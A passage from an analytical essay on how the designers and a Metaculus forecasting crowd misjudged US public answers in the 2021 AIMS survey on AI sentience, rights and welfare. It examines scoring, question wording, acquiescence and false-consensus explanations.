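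The designers had an advantage over outsiders because they wrote many of the questions themselves, but they had few earlier surveys to guide their predictions. Anthis and colleagues explain that they wrote their own questions because so few surveys had covered similar ground, and that they found no established question on whether people perceive AI as sentient. In one related experiment they describe, Spence and colleagues showed 167 undergraduates a video of a human or a robot asking for signatures on a petition for robot rights, and 46% said they would sign. In another study, Lima and colleagues asked more than 1,400 online participants about 11 possible rights for AIs, and people tended to reject most of them except protection from cruel treatment. The AIMS results are similar, with high agreement on protection from harm and only 37% support for legal rights. A forecaster who knew this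 research could have predicted the broad order of the answers, though not their exact levels.

Using wording from earlier research didn't always help the designers predict the results. They underestimated the results for the two questions about feelings and emotions, which came from a study by Wang and Krumhuber, and for the one about digital simulations, which was adapted from an established scale of anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human.

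The forecasters all worked for one small organisation, so the test is weak evidence about experts in general. They had read the same research and discussed the same questions, so they could easily have shared a mistaken assumption, which merging their ranges would not have removed. Their employer's aims are a less obvious explanation for the errors, because Sentience Institute hopes for high moral concern for AI, and wishful thinking would have led its staff to guess too high.

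Coverage alone also can't show whether the designers knew which statements would be popular, because using the same range for every statement could achieve high coverage. The researchers' summaries of the 2021 survey quote 16 agreement rates, and a range of 35% to 81% would have contained 13 of them (81%). But that range is 46 points wide, and choosing it requires knowing the results. The designers' ranges for the blackmail and welfare statements were narrower, at 27 and 13 points. Both missed, but the designers expected the blackmail statement to be about 53 percentage points more popular than the welfare statement, and it was 57 points more popular.

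## The Metaculus crowd's five forecasts

For an outside view, Sentience Institute asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict the public's answers to five of the AIMS questions. For numerical questions, users spread probability over the possible values. The combined forecast, called the "community prediction", is based on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

The questions opened on 28 February 2022 and closed on 13 March. The survey answers already existed, so no news could change them. Sentience Institute published them on 23 March.

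When a question first opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction so that early guesses don't sway later ones. It seems to have done so for only a day or two on these questions. After that, users could see the community prediction, so their forecasts were not independent. Many people also never revised their forecasts. On the proposed ban on developing sentient AI, 35 people made 51 predictions, so at least 19 people never revised theirs.

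Pauketat calls the exercise exploratory and doesn't explain how the team chose the five questions. The team already had the data and may have known which results were surprising. If it favored those questions, the crowd's errors on these five would overstate its likely errors on the whole questionnaire.

| AIMS question | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
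| Supports a global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 35 | 13% | 24.4% | 38% | 57.7% |
| Supports legal rights for sentient AIs | 30 | 8.1% | 14.8% | 25% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 37 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 6.7% | 30.3% |
| AIs may be harmful to future generations | 31 | 53% | 65.7% | 78% | 69.2% |
| AIs could ever be sentient ("yes") | 47 | 27% | 38.6% | 51% | 34.8% |

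The quartiles describe the crowd's uncertainty. For the ban, the crowd gave a 25% chance to a result below 13%, 25% to one above 38%, and 50% to one in between.

The crowd ranked the four agree-or-disagree statements correctly, from harm to future generations (most agreement) to AI welfare (least). But it underestimated agreement with three of them, by 33 points for the ban, 22 for legal rights and 27 for welfare. Adding 27 points to each of those three median forecasts would have brought them all within 7 points of the results, which suggests that the three errors had a common cause.

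### Measuring the misses by the crowd's own uncertainty

A miss of 27 points is more embarrassing for a forecaster who claimed to know the answer within a few points than for one who admitted to having little idea. To allow for this, we can divide each miss by the standard deviation of the crowd's forecast. Metaculus reports quartiles, but on a bell curve the quartiles lie 1.35 standard deviations apart, so

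rough standard deviation = (upper quartile − lower quartile) ÷ 1.35

For the ban, the standard deviation is (38 − 13) ÷ 1.35, or about 18.5 points. The result was 33.3 points, or 1.8 standard deviations, above the median.

| Question | Result minus median | Rough standard deviation | Miss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI sentience | +33.3 points | 18.5 points | +1.8 |
| Legal rights | +22.4 points | 12.5 points | +1.8 |
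| AI welfare | +26.6 points | 3.9 points | +6.9 |
| Harm to future generations | +3.5 points | 18.5 points | +0.2 |
| Sentience possible | −3.8 points | 17.8 points | −0.2 |

The ban and legal rights results were surprising, but not extremely so. On a bell curve, a result has about a 4% chance of being at least 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

The welfare figure of 6.9 standard deviations overstates how unlikely the crowd thought the result was. On a bell curve, a result that far above the middle would have a chance of less than one in a hundred billion, and the crowd was much less certain than that. The bell curve fits poorly because agreement can't fall below 0%, so a forecast centred on 3.7% has a much longer tail above the centre than below it.

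One remedy is to measure distances in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). This stretches the bottom of the percentage scale, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts about as much as one from 30% to 46%. On this scale, the welfare result is about 2.1 standard deviations above the crowd's median, and a result at least that high would have a chance of about 1 in 60. The miss is still the worst of the five, but no longer far worse than the others.

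Two of the five results fell between the crowd's quartiles, and a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three, so the number of hits doesn't reveal the problem with the forecasts. With so few questions, the size of the misses is much more informative than their number.

### Would a flat guess have done better?

Metaculus compares each forecast with a flat guess, which treats every possible answer as equally likely. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a flat guess gives each percentage point a probability of 1%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the baseline score for such a question in a way that amounts to

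baseline score = 100 × ln(forecast's density at the result ÷ flat guess's density) ÷ 2

Here "density" is the probability per percentage point, and ln is the natural logarithm. A flat guess always scores 0. A positive score means the forecaster gave the actual result more probability than a flat guess does, and a negative score means less.

The page for the ban question, Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed with* (2022), lists a score of −37.8 for the crowd. That implies the crowd's probability density at the actual result was e raised to the power −0.756, or 0.47, times that of a flat guess. The crowd therefore gave the percentage point around the result a probability of about 0.47%, compared with 1% for a flat guess.

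| Question | Crowd's baseline score | Density at the result, relative to a flat guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI sentience | −37.8 | 0.47 |
| Legal rights | −20.5 | 0.66 |
| AI welfare | −94.5 | 0.15 |
| Harm to future generations | +19.8 | 1.49 |
| Sentience possible | +29.0 | 1.79 |

On the ban, legal rights and welfare questions, a flat guess that treated every answer as equally likely would have beaten the crowd. The crowd's average score over all five questions is −20.8, compared with an average of +13 on Metaculus questions of this type as of November 2023. Most of the shortfall comes from the welfare question. Without it, the crowd's average would be −2.4, almost level with a flat guess.

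We can also use these scores to check the standardised misses. A bell curve with the crowd's median and quartiles would have a relative density of 0.43 at the ban result and 0.65 at the legal rights result, close to the 0.47 and 0.66 in the table. For welfare, a bell curve would give practically zero, while the log-odds version gives 0.17, close to the actual 0.15. So 1.8 standard deviations describes the misses on the ban and legal rights fairly well, and about 2 describes the welfare miss much better than 7 does. The match can't be exact, because Metaculus averages a score over the whole time a question is open, while the quartiles come from a single forecast.

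Metaculus introduced baseline scores after these questions closed. In 2022, users competed for points under an older system, which was also a proper scoring rule, so they had the same reason to report what they believed. Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions aren't very informative, and scores on five related questions about one survey are not much more informative than a score on one question.

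The crowd also has a positive "peer score" on every question, including 53.5 for the ban and 42.3 for welfare. A peer score compares a forecast with the others on the same question, so the combined forecast beat the average participant each time. Combined forecasts normally do this because individual errors partly cancel. On the three questions where a flat guess would have beaten the crowd, typical participants therefore did even worse than the crowd.

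At the time, the site also produced a "Metaculus prediction", which used a model to calibrate and weight each user's forecasts. Its median was further from the result than the community prediction's on four of the five questions, and its quartiles were closer together on all five. For legal rights, the community prediction had a median of 14.8% and an upper quartile of 25%, the Metaculus prediction had 14.2% and 22%, and the result was 37.2%. The exception was the ban, where the Metaculus prediction's median was half a point higher. Users with better records apparently had the same view of the public as other users, but were more confident in it.

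### What the questions asked for

The four questions about agreement asked what percentage of US adults "agreed with the statement". Sentience Institute settled them with the agreement rate, which counts "somewhat agree" and leaves out people with no opinion, but neither detail is in the question titles. Someone who read only the title could reasonably have predicted the share of all adults who agreed, or counted only people who agreed without reservation. Either reading leads to a lower number.

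Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer, to a legal contract. It says that when careful readers can understand the criteria in two ways, some are likely to get a poor score through no fault of their own. Even two of the survey's designers had misread "agreement", so some Metaculus users probably did too.

The choice of denominator can't explain most of the crowd's error on the ban, because about 48% of all respondents supported it, well above the crowd's upper quartile of 38%. The crowd came within 4 points on the statement about future generations, which had the same ambiguous wording. It also came within 4 points on the possibility of sentience, where the question title specified the answer "Yes" and so left forecasters less to misread.

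### Two small misses

Pauketat counts harm to future generations among four items that the crowd underestimated, but the survey team wrote in its 2025 paper that forecasters did not underestimate perceived threat. Both descriptions fit the figures. The result was 3.5 points above the median forecast, so the forecast was technically too low. But that gap is only slightly larger than the survey's margin of error of about 3 points, and the crowd had thought anything from 53% to 78% quite likely. The later description is better for judging how well the crowd understood the public, because this forecast was about as accurate as anyone could hope for.

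The same goes for the one item the crowd overestimated, whether artificial sentience is possible. Pauketat writes that the public was less certain about this than forecasters had expected. The crowd's median was 3.8 points too high, a miss of 0.2 standard deviations. Forecasters also predicted only the share answering "yes", so a lower share than expected could mean that more people were unsure or that more were convinced machines can never be sentient.

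The crowd accurately forecast people's fear of AI and their belief that AI sentience is possible. It greatly underestimated their support for legal rights and for the importance of AI welfare, and it also underestimated their support for a ban on developing sentient AI. Its good and bad forecasts don't divide neatly between optimism and pessimism about AI. Pauketat and colleagues found that caution about developing artificial sentience, measured by support for the ban and two related items, was not correlated with moral consideration of sentient AIs. The error on the ban is therefore poor evidence that the crowd underestimated people's sympathy for machines.

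### What kind of experts these were

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and make forecasts. Users don't stake money, though some tournaments offer cash prizes. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they take part to climb the accuracy leaderboards, learn about the world and have fun. Pauketat reports how many people forecast each AIMS question but not their backgrounds. AI and effective altruism are among the site's main subjects, so the participants had probably read more about AI than most Americans.

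The case for calling Metaculus forecasters experts rests on the site's record. Metaculus reports that its community prediction scored in the 99.5th percentile in one forecasting contest in 2023, and that its forecasts of the 2022 US midterm elections outperformed those of real-money prediction markets and the polling site FiveThirtyEight. Metaculus chose these successes itself, but they suggest that the crowd can forecast well, and the midterms were also about what Americans think.

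The Metaculus crowd's success with elections is weak evidence of how well it would forecast the AIMS survey. Election forecasters have polls of the same voters on the same choice, and decades of past results that show how far off such polls tend to be. People forecasting the AIMS survey had to imagine how strangers would respond to a statement about robot welfare, and they had little to check their guesses against.

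Combining forecasts can't make up for that lack of information if all the forecasters make the same assumptions. Metaculus says crowds tend to be accurate because individual biases generally balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". On the ban, legal rights and welfare, the group mostly shared a bias. Another thousand similar users would probably have made the medians steadier but no closer to the results.

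The exercise is best read as a test of practised generalists with an interest in AI, working without relevant polls. We can infer little from it about how AI researchers or survey methodologists would have done. The designers, who knew the questionnaire, are the only specialists whose forecasts we can compare with the crowd's, and Pauketat cautions that the two sets had different formats. For the welfare statement, a rough conversion on the log-odds scale gives the crowd an 80% range of about 1% to 14%, against the designers' 7% to 20%. Both ranges were far too low, but the designers' was closer, with an interval score of 116 against about 174 for the crowd (lower is better).

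## Did the forecasters misjudge the public or the questionnaire?

A survey result depends on what people think and on how the researchers ask them. Suppose a Metaculus user believed that about a quarter of Americans would seriously back a ban on developing sentient AI, and forecast the same share for the survey. The user could be right about the public and still miss the published 58% by more than 30 points, by overlooking that ticking "somewhat agree" on a questionnaire takes much less conviction than seriously backing a ban.

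Pauketat and colleagues also question whether the moral concern they found reflects public opinion or the design of their survey. In a footnote they define public opinion as "the stated opinions of people", and by that standard the forecasters were wrong. But anyone who wants to know how Americans would react to a real proposal also needs to know whether different wording would change their answers.

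This excuse applies less to the survey's designers than to the crowd. They wrote the statements and chose the scale, so their task included allowing for the effects of both. Some of their errors were also on the slider questions about machines' feelings and emotions, which gave respondents no statement to agree with.

### People with no opinion

The easiest feature to correct for is the denominator, because Pauketat reports how many respondents chose "no opinion" on each of the crowd's four agree-or-disagree statements. To count these people, whom the agreement rate leaves out:

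support among everyone = agreement rate × (1 − share with no opinion)

For the ban, this gives 57.7% × (1 − 0.169) = 48.0%.

| Statement | Crowd's median | Agreement rate | No opinion | Support among everyone | Crowd's miss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI sentience | 24.4% | 57.7% | 16.9% | 48.0% | +33.3, then +23.6 |
| Legal rights | 14.8% | 37.2% | 14.5% | 31.8% | +22.4, then +17.0 |
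| AI welfare | 3.7% | 30.3% | 11.9% | 26.7% | +26.6, then +23.0 |
| Harm to future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% | 9.5% | 62.6% | +3.5, then −3.1 |

The three large forecasting errors shrink by a little under a quarter on average, and all three results stay above the upper quartiles of the crowd's forecasts. The small error on harm to future generations reverses direction, so by this count the crowd slightly overestimated how threatened people feel.

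The recalculated figures are also the lowest that any way of counting these respondents could produce. If the survey had not offered a "no opinion" option, support for the ban would have been between 48.0%, if everyone who chose that option had disagreed, and 64.8%, if they had all agreed. Some of them may have had a view but not wanted to work it out. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, left out a neutral answer for this reason, citing research by Krosnick and colleagues on people who use such options to avoid thinking.

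A forecaster's error would be easier to excuse if they had also ignored "somewhat agree". The crowd's medians would match the share of all respondents who chose "agree" or "strongly agree" only if "somewhat agree" made up about half of the support for the ban and for legal rights, and 86% of the support for AI welfare. About half is quite possible, but 86% is much harder to believe.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

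*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on surveys in AI research, lists acquiescence among their known limitations. One explanation is that people don't like to contradict the apparent authority of a questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's 1999 estimate that the effect is around 10%.

Suppose acquiescence added 10 percentage points to each AIMS result. Subtracting them from the recalculated figures leaves 38% for the ban, 22% for legal rights, 17% for AI welfare and 53% for harm to future generations. The crowd's forecast for legal rights is now reasonably accurate, and the ban result is at the crowd's upper quartile. AI welfare is still far above its upper quartile of 6.7%. But the forecast on harm to future generations, which had been the crowd's best, is now 13 points too high. All four statements used the same scale, so it would be arbitrary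 to apply the correction only where it improves the forecast. Together, the two corrections cut the average miss from 21 points to 12.

Pauketat and colleagues defend their survey design by pointing to statements with a less positive framing. Most respondents with an opinion also agreed that AIs may be harmful and that they should be subservient to humans, which gives the researchers confidence in the results as a whole. This is good evidence that the survey didn't push people towards sympathy for AIs, but weak evidence against acquiescence, because a person who agrees with everything would agree with those statements too.

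Pairs of opposite statements make a better test. If acquiescence is strong, more people will agree with a statement than disagree with its opposite. Dreksler and colleagues included two such pairs in their 2024 survey, though they didn't use them for this purpose. In the public sample, 44.1% agreed that developers should try to avoid building AI systems with subjective experience, and 45.6% disagreed that developers should try to build them. Similarly, 27.1% agreed that developers should try to build them, and 25.6% disagreed that developers should try to avoid it. The two 1.5-point differences cancel out, so this pair shows no sign of acquiescence. The other pair, on whether governments should encourage or discourage such systems, had more disagreement than acquiescence would predict. That pair is a weaker test, because some people may have wanted governments to do neither.

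In a second AIMS questionnaire in 2023, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), people who agreed more with bans and warnings about AI tended to agree less with statements about treating AIs well. Strong acquiescence would have made the same people agree more with both, so it can't have been the main influence on the answers, though it may have raised the averages somewhat. The questionnaire also asked people whether they supported government regulation that slows down AI development and, separately, whether they opposed it. Anthis and colleagues report that 71.0% agreed with the supportive version and that a substantial majority remained after they allowed for acquiescence.

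Ten points is therefore probably too large a correction.

### A survey that takes sentient AI for granted

Many AIMS statements describe how people should treat sentient AIs, without first asking whether there could be any. Pauketat and colleagues accept that this probably implied that sentient AI is possible, and that some people may have gone along with the premise to give a reasonable answer. They included a "no opinion" option partly to give such people an alternative. But about 24% of respondents said that AIs could never be sentient, and only 14.5% had no opinion on legal rights for sentient AIs. So at least 9% of the sample thought sentient AIs were impossible but still took a position on their rights.

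These people may have meant that a machine deserves rights if it really can suffer, and they could believe that while thinking no machine ever will. Pauketat and colleagues decided against asking explicitly hypothetical questions because they planned to repeat the survey for years, and people might interpret a hypothetical differently as the technology changed.

In 2023 the researchers showed one sample ten of the statements with the word "sentient" and another sample the same statements without it. Agreement was higher with the word for all ten statements, by about 12 points on average.

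| Statement | All AIs | Sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| Support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| They deserve to be in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| Support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% |

The gap for physical damage was the largest of the ten, at 18.9 points, and the gap for campaigns against exploitation was the smallest. People were evidently responding to the content of the statements, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that they agreed with everything.

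Besides differing in that word, the two versions came from different questionnaires. The statements about sentient AIs were in the main one, which had a moral framing, and those about all AIs were in the second, which concentrated on risk and safety. The surrounding questions may have affected the answers, because support for the ban on AI sentience, which was worded identically in both, was 61.5% in the main questionnaire and 69.5% in the second. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the accompanying questions, the later date or chance could explain the gap. Chance alone is unlikely to produce an 8-point difference between samples of this size.

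Still, this feature of the survey does little to excuse the crowd's errors. The Metaculus question titles quoted the statements in full, so forecasters could see the word "sentient" and allow for it. Even without the word, support for legal rights was 12 points above the crowd's median. The crowd also missed by 27 points on the AI welfare statement, which did not contain the word.

### Opinions formed on the spot

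Most respondents had probably never considered whether a robot should have legal rights, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who have thought little about a subject may give unstable answers. In the 2021 AIMS survey, for example, 42% of respondents chose the "not sure" option when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. When asked how many years it would take, most of those who thought it would happen at all gave a figure of 20 years or less. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that people sound much less certain when answering the first question than the second.

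Other changes of wording made less difference. In 2023, respondents rated "robots/AIs" at 36.5 out of 100 for having feelings, while a separate sample rated "large language models" at 31.9. The second questionnaire also asked twice about a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 69.1% after the case for the pause and 65.9% after the critics' case against it.

Answers that people make up on the spot can also be quite predictable in aggregate. Support for legal rights for sentient AIs was 37.2% in 2021 and 37.7% in 2023, even though the respondents were different and ChatGPT had been released in between. Agreement that AI welfare is among the most important social issues was 30.3% in the 2021 survey and 29.8% in the 2023 questionnaire about risk. Something in the statements leads about the same share of people to agree each time, whereas roughly random answers would cluster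 around the middle of the scale. A forecaster with a good sense of how people respond to such statements could have predicted that share.

### One ban, several answers

The crowd's forecast for the ban looks much better when compared with a different survey. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 383 members of their public sample whether governments should ban the development and deployment of AI systems with subjective experience. Of these, 31.3% agreed, 40.7% disagreed, 21.2% neither agreed nor disagreed and 6.8% didn't know. The middle 50% of the crowd's probability distribution ran from 13% to 38%, so its forecast would have been a good one for this survey.

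Part of the difference comes from the neutral answer, which AIMS didn't offer. The closest equivalent to the AIMS agreement rate is support among people who didn't choose neutral, which is 31.3 ÷ (31.3 + 40.7), or about 43%.

The two surveys also recruited people differently. Dreksler and colleagues used Prolific, a platform whose members take part in studies for pay. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared the two approaches by giving the AIMS survey in late 2024 to a main sample of 1,099 adults, recruited as before through Ipsos and other panels, and to 1,510 adults on Prolific. Support for the ban was 66% in the main sample and 57% on Prolific.

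| Survey | Sample | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, late 2021 | Main | 57.7% |
| AIMS, spring 2023 | Main | 61.5% |
| AIMS, second questionnaire, mid-2023 | Main | 69.5% |
| AIMS, late 2024 | Main | 66% |
| AIMS, late 2024 | Prolific | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024, people who took a side | Prolific | 43% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024, everyone | Prolific | 31% |

The three figures from Prolific are the most useful to compare because they come from the same platform in the same year. Support falls from 57% to 43% when the questionnaire changes, and from 43% to 31% when the total includes people who took no side. Only about 276 people took a side, so the 43% has a margin of error of 6 points, but the 14-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

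Differences in content could explain that gap. AIMS asked about a "global" ban on sentient AI, while the other survey asked about a ban by governments on AI with subjective experience, which is a broader idea than sentience. The neighbouring statements may have mattered more. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person seven statements drawn at random from a list of fourteen, which included milder measures. In their public sample, 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems now, and 85% wanted developers to put safeguards in place now. In AIMS, half of the twelve policy statements began with support for a global ban, and the milder ones were about protecting AIs, so a respondent who was merely uneasy about sentient AI had few ways to express it other than backing a ban.

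The Prolific sample and the main sample differed significantly on 82% of the AIMS items. Prolific users were more educated and more liberal, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. Yet demographics and experience with AI accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, and controlling for them widened the gap in perceived threat.

The main sample scored higher than the Prolific sample on all six indices that the researchers compared, including moral concern for AIs, caution about developing sentient ones and perceived threat. A stronger tendency to agree, or to choose the high end of any scale, would explain all of these differences, though Pauketat and colleagues don't test this explanation. Greater sympathy for AIs would not explain the higher scores for caution and threat. The surveys included an attention check to remove careless respondents,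 but in the 2023 questionnaire about risk the correct response was "Agree", so someone who ticked "Agree" throughout would have passed. The main sample matches the census better and is the better guide to the country, but the tendency to agree may have affected its results more than those from Prolific.

These comparisons suggest that the questionnaire accounts for most of the crowd's error on the ban. Nobody ran the Dreksler version in 2021, and opinion may have shifted by 2024. But AIMS recorded rising support over those years, so the Dreksler figure would probably have been no higher in 2021.

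### The slaughterhouse precedent

Sentience Institute had encountered a similar puzzle in its work on farmed animals. Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming* reports that the institute's 2017 poll found 47% of Americans would support a ban on slaughterhouses, although only about 1% identified as vegetarian. A separate team repeated the question in 2018 and also found 47% support, which fell to 34% after the team adjusted for people who had not understood the question.

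The researchers had also predicted the results of the slaughterhouse poll. Faunalytics' *Public Opinion On Animal Farming* reports that respondents were more opposed to animal farming than the researchers expected, with 33% agreeing to ban it altogether. So the institute had already seen agree-or-disagree statements draw more support for a radical proposal than its staff predicted, and it modelled some of the AIMS policy statements on its earlier questions about animal farming. The designers could have raised their AIMS forecasts in response, and perhaps they did, but the forecasts were still too low.

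The research organisation Rethink Priorities then tested how firm the support was. Its paper *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports a preregistered experiment with 700 people. Among respondents who saw arguments for and against a ban on slaughterhouses and had to explain their reasoning, 7.9% supported the ban (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 14.0%). Rethink Priorities puts support in the earlier surveys at about 39% to 43%, so support was roughly four-fifths lower in the experiment.

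Reading arguments can change people's minds, and having to justify an answer may favour the status quo, so it would be premature to treat 7.9% as the true figure and dismiss the rest as an illusion. The original poll measured how people react to a proposal they have just met, while the experiment came closer to measuring how they might react after a public campaign with two sides. A forecaster should expect a high number from the poll and a low number from the experiment. Nobody has run the same experiment on a ban on sentient AI, but the slaughterhouse result is a good reason to doubt that half the country would keep supporting one in a real debate.

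### Rights and welfare

The crowd's forecast on the ban looked good against the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, but its forecast on legal rights looks no better against that survey than against AIMS. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Of the whole public sample, including people who took no side, 48% agreed that the system should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment, and 36% that it should be able to exercise some civil and political rights, such as voting. The crowd's median for legal rights was 14.8%, and the AIMS result, counted the same way, was 31.8%. The public sample came from Prolific, whose users tend to show less moral concern for AIs than the main AIMS sample, so a national sample might well have given higher figures.

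Changing the questionnaire doesn't remove the error on legal rights. Leaving out people with no opinion accounts for about 5 points of the crowd's 22-point error, and acquiescence for perhaps another 5. At least half of the error seems to come from misjudging how willing people are to grant rights to a machine that can feel.

AI welfare is the hardest to judge. The result hardly changed between questionnaires, and even the full correction for acquiescence leaves it 13 points above the crowd's median. However, respondents were asked whether AI welfare is "one of the most important social issues in the world today", and people can agree with that about any number of issues without ranking them. In the 2023 questionnaire about risk, 72.4% said much the same about the safety of AI. Dreksler and colleagues caution that surveys like these can misrepresent how much people care about an issue relative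 to other concerns. A forecaster who guessed 3.7% may have been estimating how many Americans would list robot welfare among the world's main problems, and 3.7% could easily have been too high for that.

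## Why the errors ran mostly one way

The survey's wording explains part of the gap between the forecasts and the results. It doesn't explain why forecasters failed to allow for the wording, or why the designers guessed too low three times as often as too high. It also doesn't explain why the crowd's three large errors, on the ban, legal rights and AI welfare, were all in the same direction.

Several explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions.

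| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| False consensus: forecasters overestimate how many people share their view | Opponents of a proposal guess too low, and supporters guess too high |
| Sympathisers think their concern is rarer than it is | People who care about AIs guess too low on moral concern |
| Specialists find it hard to imagine seeing feelings in a machine | Guesses are too low on feelings and emotions, but not on reasoning |
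| Forecasters picture an educated, online public | Guesses are too low wherever such people score lower than the country |
| Without a precedent, forecasters start from a figure near zero | Guesses are too low on new causes and proposals, but not on familiar worries |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and nobody recorded what the forecasters were thinking, so we can only check which errors each explanation fits.

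### Did forecasters assume the public agreed with them?

Some reliance on one's own view is reasonable. People who know nothing else about a group can treat themselves as a sample of one. If they start out thinking every level of support equally likely, the standard formula gives

expected support = (number in the sample who agree + 1) ÷ (sample size + 2)

This comes to 67% for someone who agrees with a statement and 33% for someone who doesn't. So supporters and opponents can reasonably guess differently, but forecasters make a mistake if they have better evidence and still give their own view too much weight.

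*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of AI-written messages, found a weak link of this kind. Participants who used chatbots more also thought that more other people used them, with correlations of 0.2 or higher. But they didn't simply generalise from the people they knew, since on average they thought that 34% of their friends, relatives and other close contacts had ever used a chatbot to write messages, compared with 42% of the general population.

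Pauketat doesn't report what the Metaculus users themselves thought about the five AIMS statements, so a test of false consensus has to use another group's views, and AI researchers are a rough substitute. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 66% of AI researchers disagreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, and 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems. The Metaculus users' median forecast of public support for a ban was 24.4%, about what one might expect among technology-minded people, so false consensus could explain that forecast.

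It does much worse on the question of whether AI could ever be sentient. Suppose a forecast is a mixture of the forecasters' own view and the true public figure. The weight on their own view is then

weight = (forecast − public figure) ÷ (own group's figure − public figure)

For the ban, with 17% as the group's own figure, the weight on its own opinion is (24.4 − 57.7) ÷ (17 − 57.7), or 0.82. For the possibility of sentience, the nearest equivalent figure is the 67% of AI researchers who told Dreksler and colleagues that AI systems able to suffer could become a reality. The weight is then (38.6 − 34.8) ÷ (67 − 34.8), or 0.12. It would be odd for the same group to rely almost entirely on its own opinion in one forecast and hardly at all in another. The stand-in figures are crude, but better ones would have to be very different to make the two weights similar. The questionnaire also seems to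 account for most of the error on the ban, which leaves less than the raw 33 points for false consensus to explain.

It isn't clear that technology-minded people differ much from the public on AI welfare and legal rights. Dreksler and colleagues asked both of their samples whether society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for their own sake. Both samples were largely divided, and their answers did not differ significantly. In both, support was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. A forecaster who held a typical AI researcher's views and assumed the public shared them would not have been far wrong.

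The designers are the clearest counterexample to false consensus. They had chosen to work on artificial sentience, so they were presumably more likely than other Americans to think AI welfare is an important social issue. False consensus would have led them to overestimate how many people agreed with that statement, but their guesses were far too low.

Sentience Institute could have tested this directly, with little extra work, by asking each forecaster to answer the AIMS questions as well as predict the results. That would have shown whether forecasters who supported a ban predicted more support for it than those who opposed it.

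### Differences of opinion are not forecasting errors

Experts and the public disagree about much to do with AI, but this disagreement doesn't by itself show that experts misjudge the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives some of the largest gaps. On AI's effect on jobs, 73% of experts are positive, compared with 23% of the public. The figures are 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

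These figures measure people's own views. An Anthropic employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery may know that most Americans don't. The 52-point gap shows how far off employees would be if they assumed that the public agreed with them, but not whether they make that assumption.

Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This similarity could help an expert predict what the public thinks. An employee who knew how little a typical worker expects of AI could use their own reasoning to predict that worker's view of unemployment, but would get it wrong if they assumed the worker shared their conclusions.

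Direct evidence on prediction requires studies that ask people to guess what others believe. Dreksler and colleagues did this with their two samples. Half of the respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2034, then guessed the median answer among AI researchers and among the public.

| Who guessed | Whose median | Actual median | Median guess | Average guess |
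|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| AI researchers | The public | 30% | 50% | 53% |
| The public | AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 48% |
| The public | The public | 30% | 40% | 44% |

Researchers and members of the public who estimated the chance of AI sentience guessed too high for both groups. Those who instead gave the year by which the chance would reach 50% were right about their own group's median of 2050 but guessed too early for the other group. The median researcher guessed 2040 for the public, and the median member of the public guessed 2035 for researchers.

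The size of the difference between researchers' opinions and the public's is evidently a poor guide to the size of a forecasting error. The researchers' own median for 2034 was only 5 points from the public's, but their typical guess about the public was 20 points too high. AI researchers are about twice as likely as the public to think sentient AI is possible, yet the Metaculus crowd's forecast on that question missed by only 4 points.

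These errors also count against any general theory that experts underestimate the public's openness to artificial minds, because here the experts overestimated it. One possible reason for the overestimate is that 50% is a natural guess for someone who has no idea, and guesses that drift towards the middle of the scale will be too high when the true figure is low. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the errors came from how they asked the question or from something specific to beliefs about AI.

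A drift towards 50% can't explain the AIMS errors. The results for legal rights and AI welfare were both below 50%, so such a drift would have raised the crowd's forecasts. The crowd's median forecasts were 14.8% for legal rights and 3.7% for AI welfare, so something else lowered them by more than any drift raised them.

### Thinking that few other people care

People who hold a common opinion can believe that it is rare. The best-known recent example comes from *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022), which surveyed 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported each of several major climate policies, but respondents estimated that support at only 37% to 43% on average. Between 80% and 90% guessed too low.

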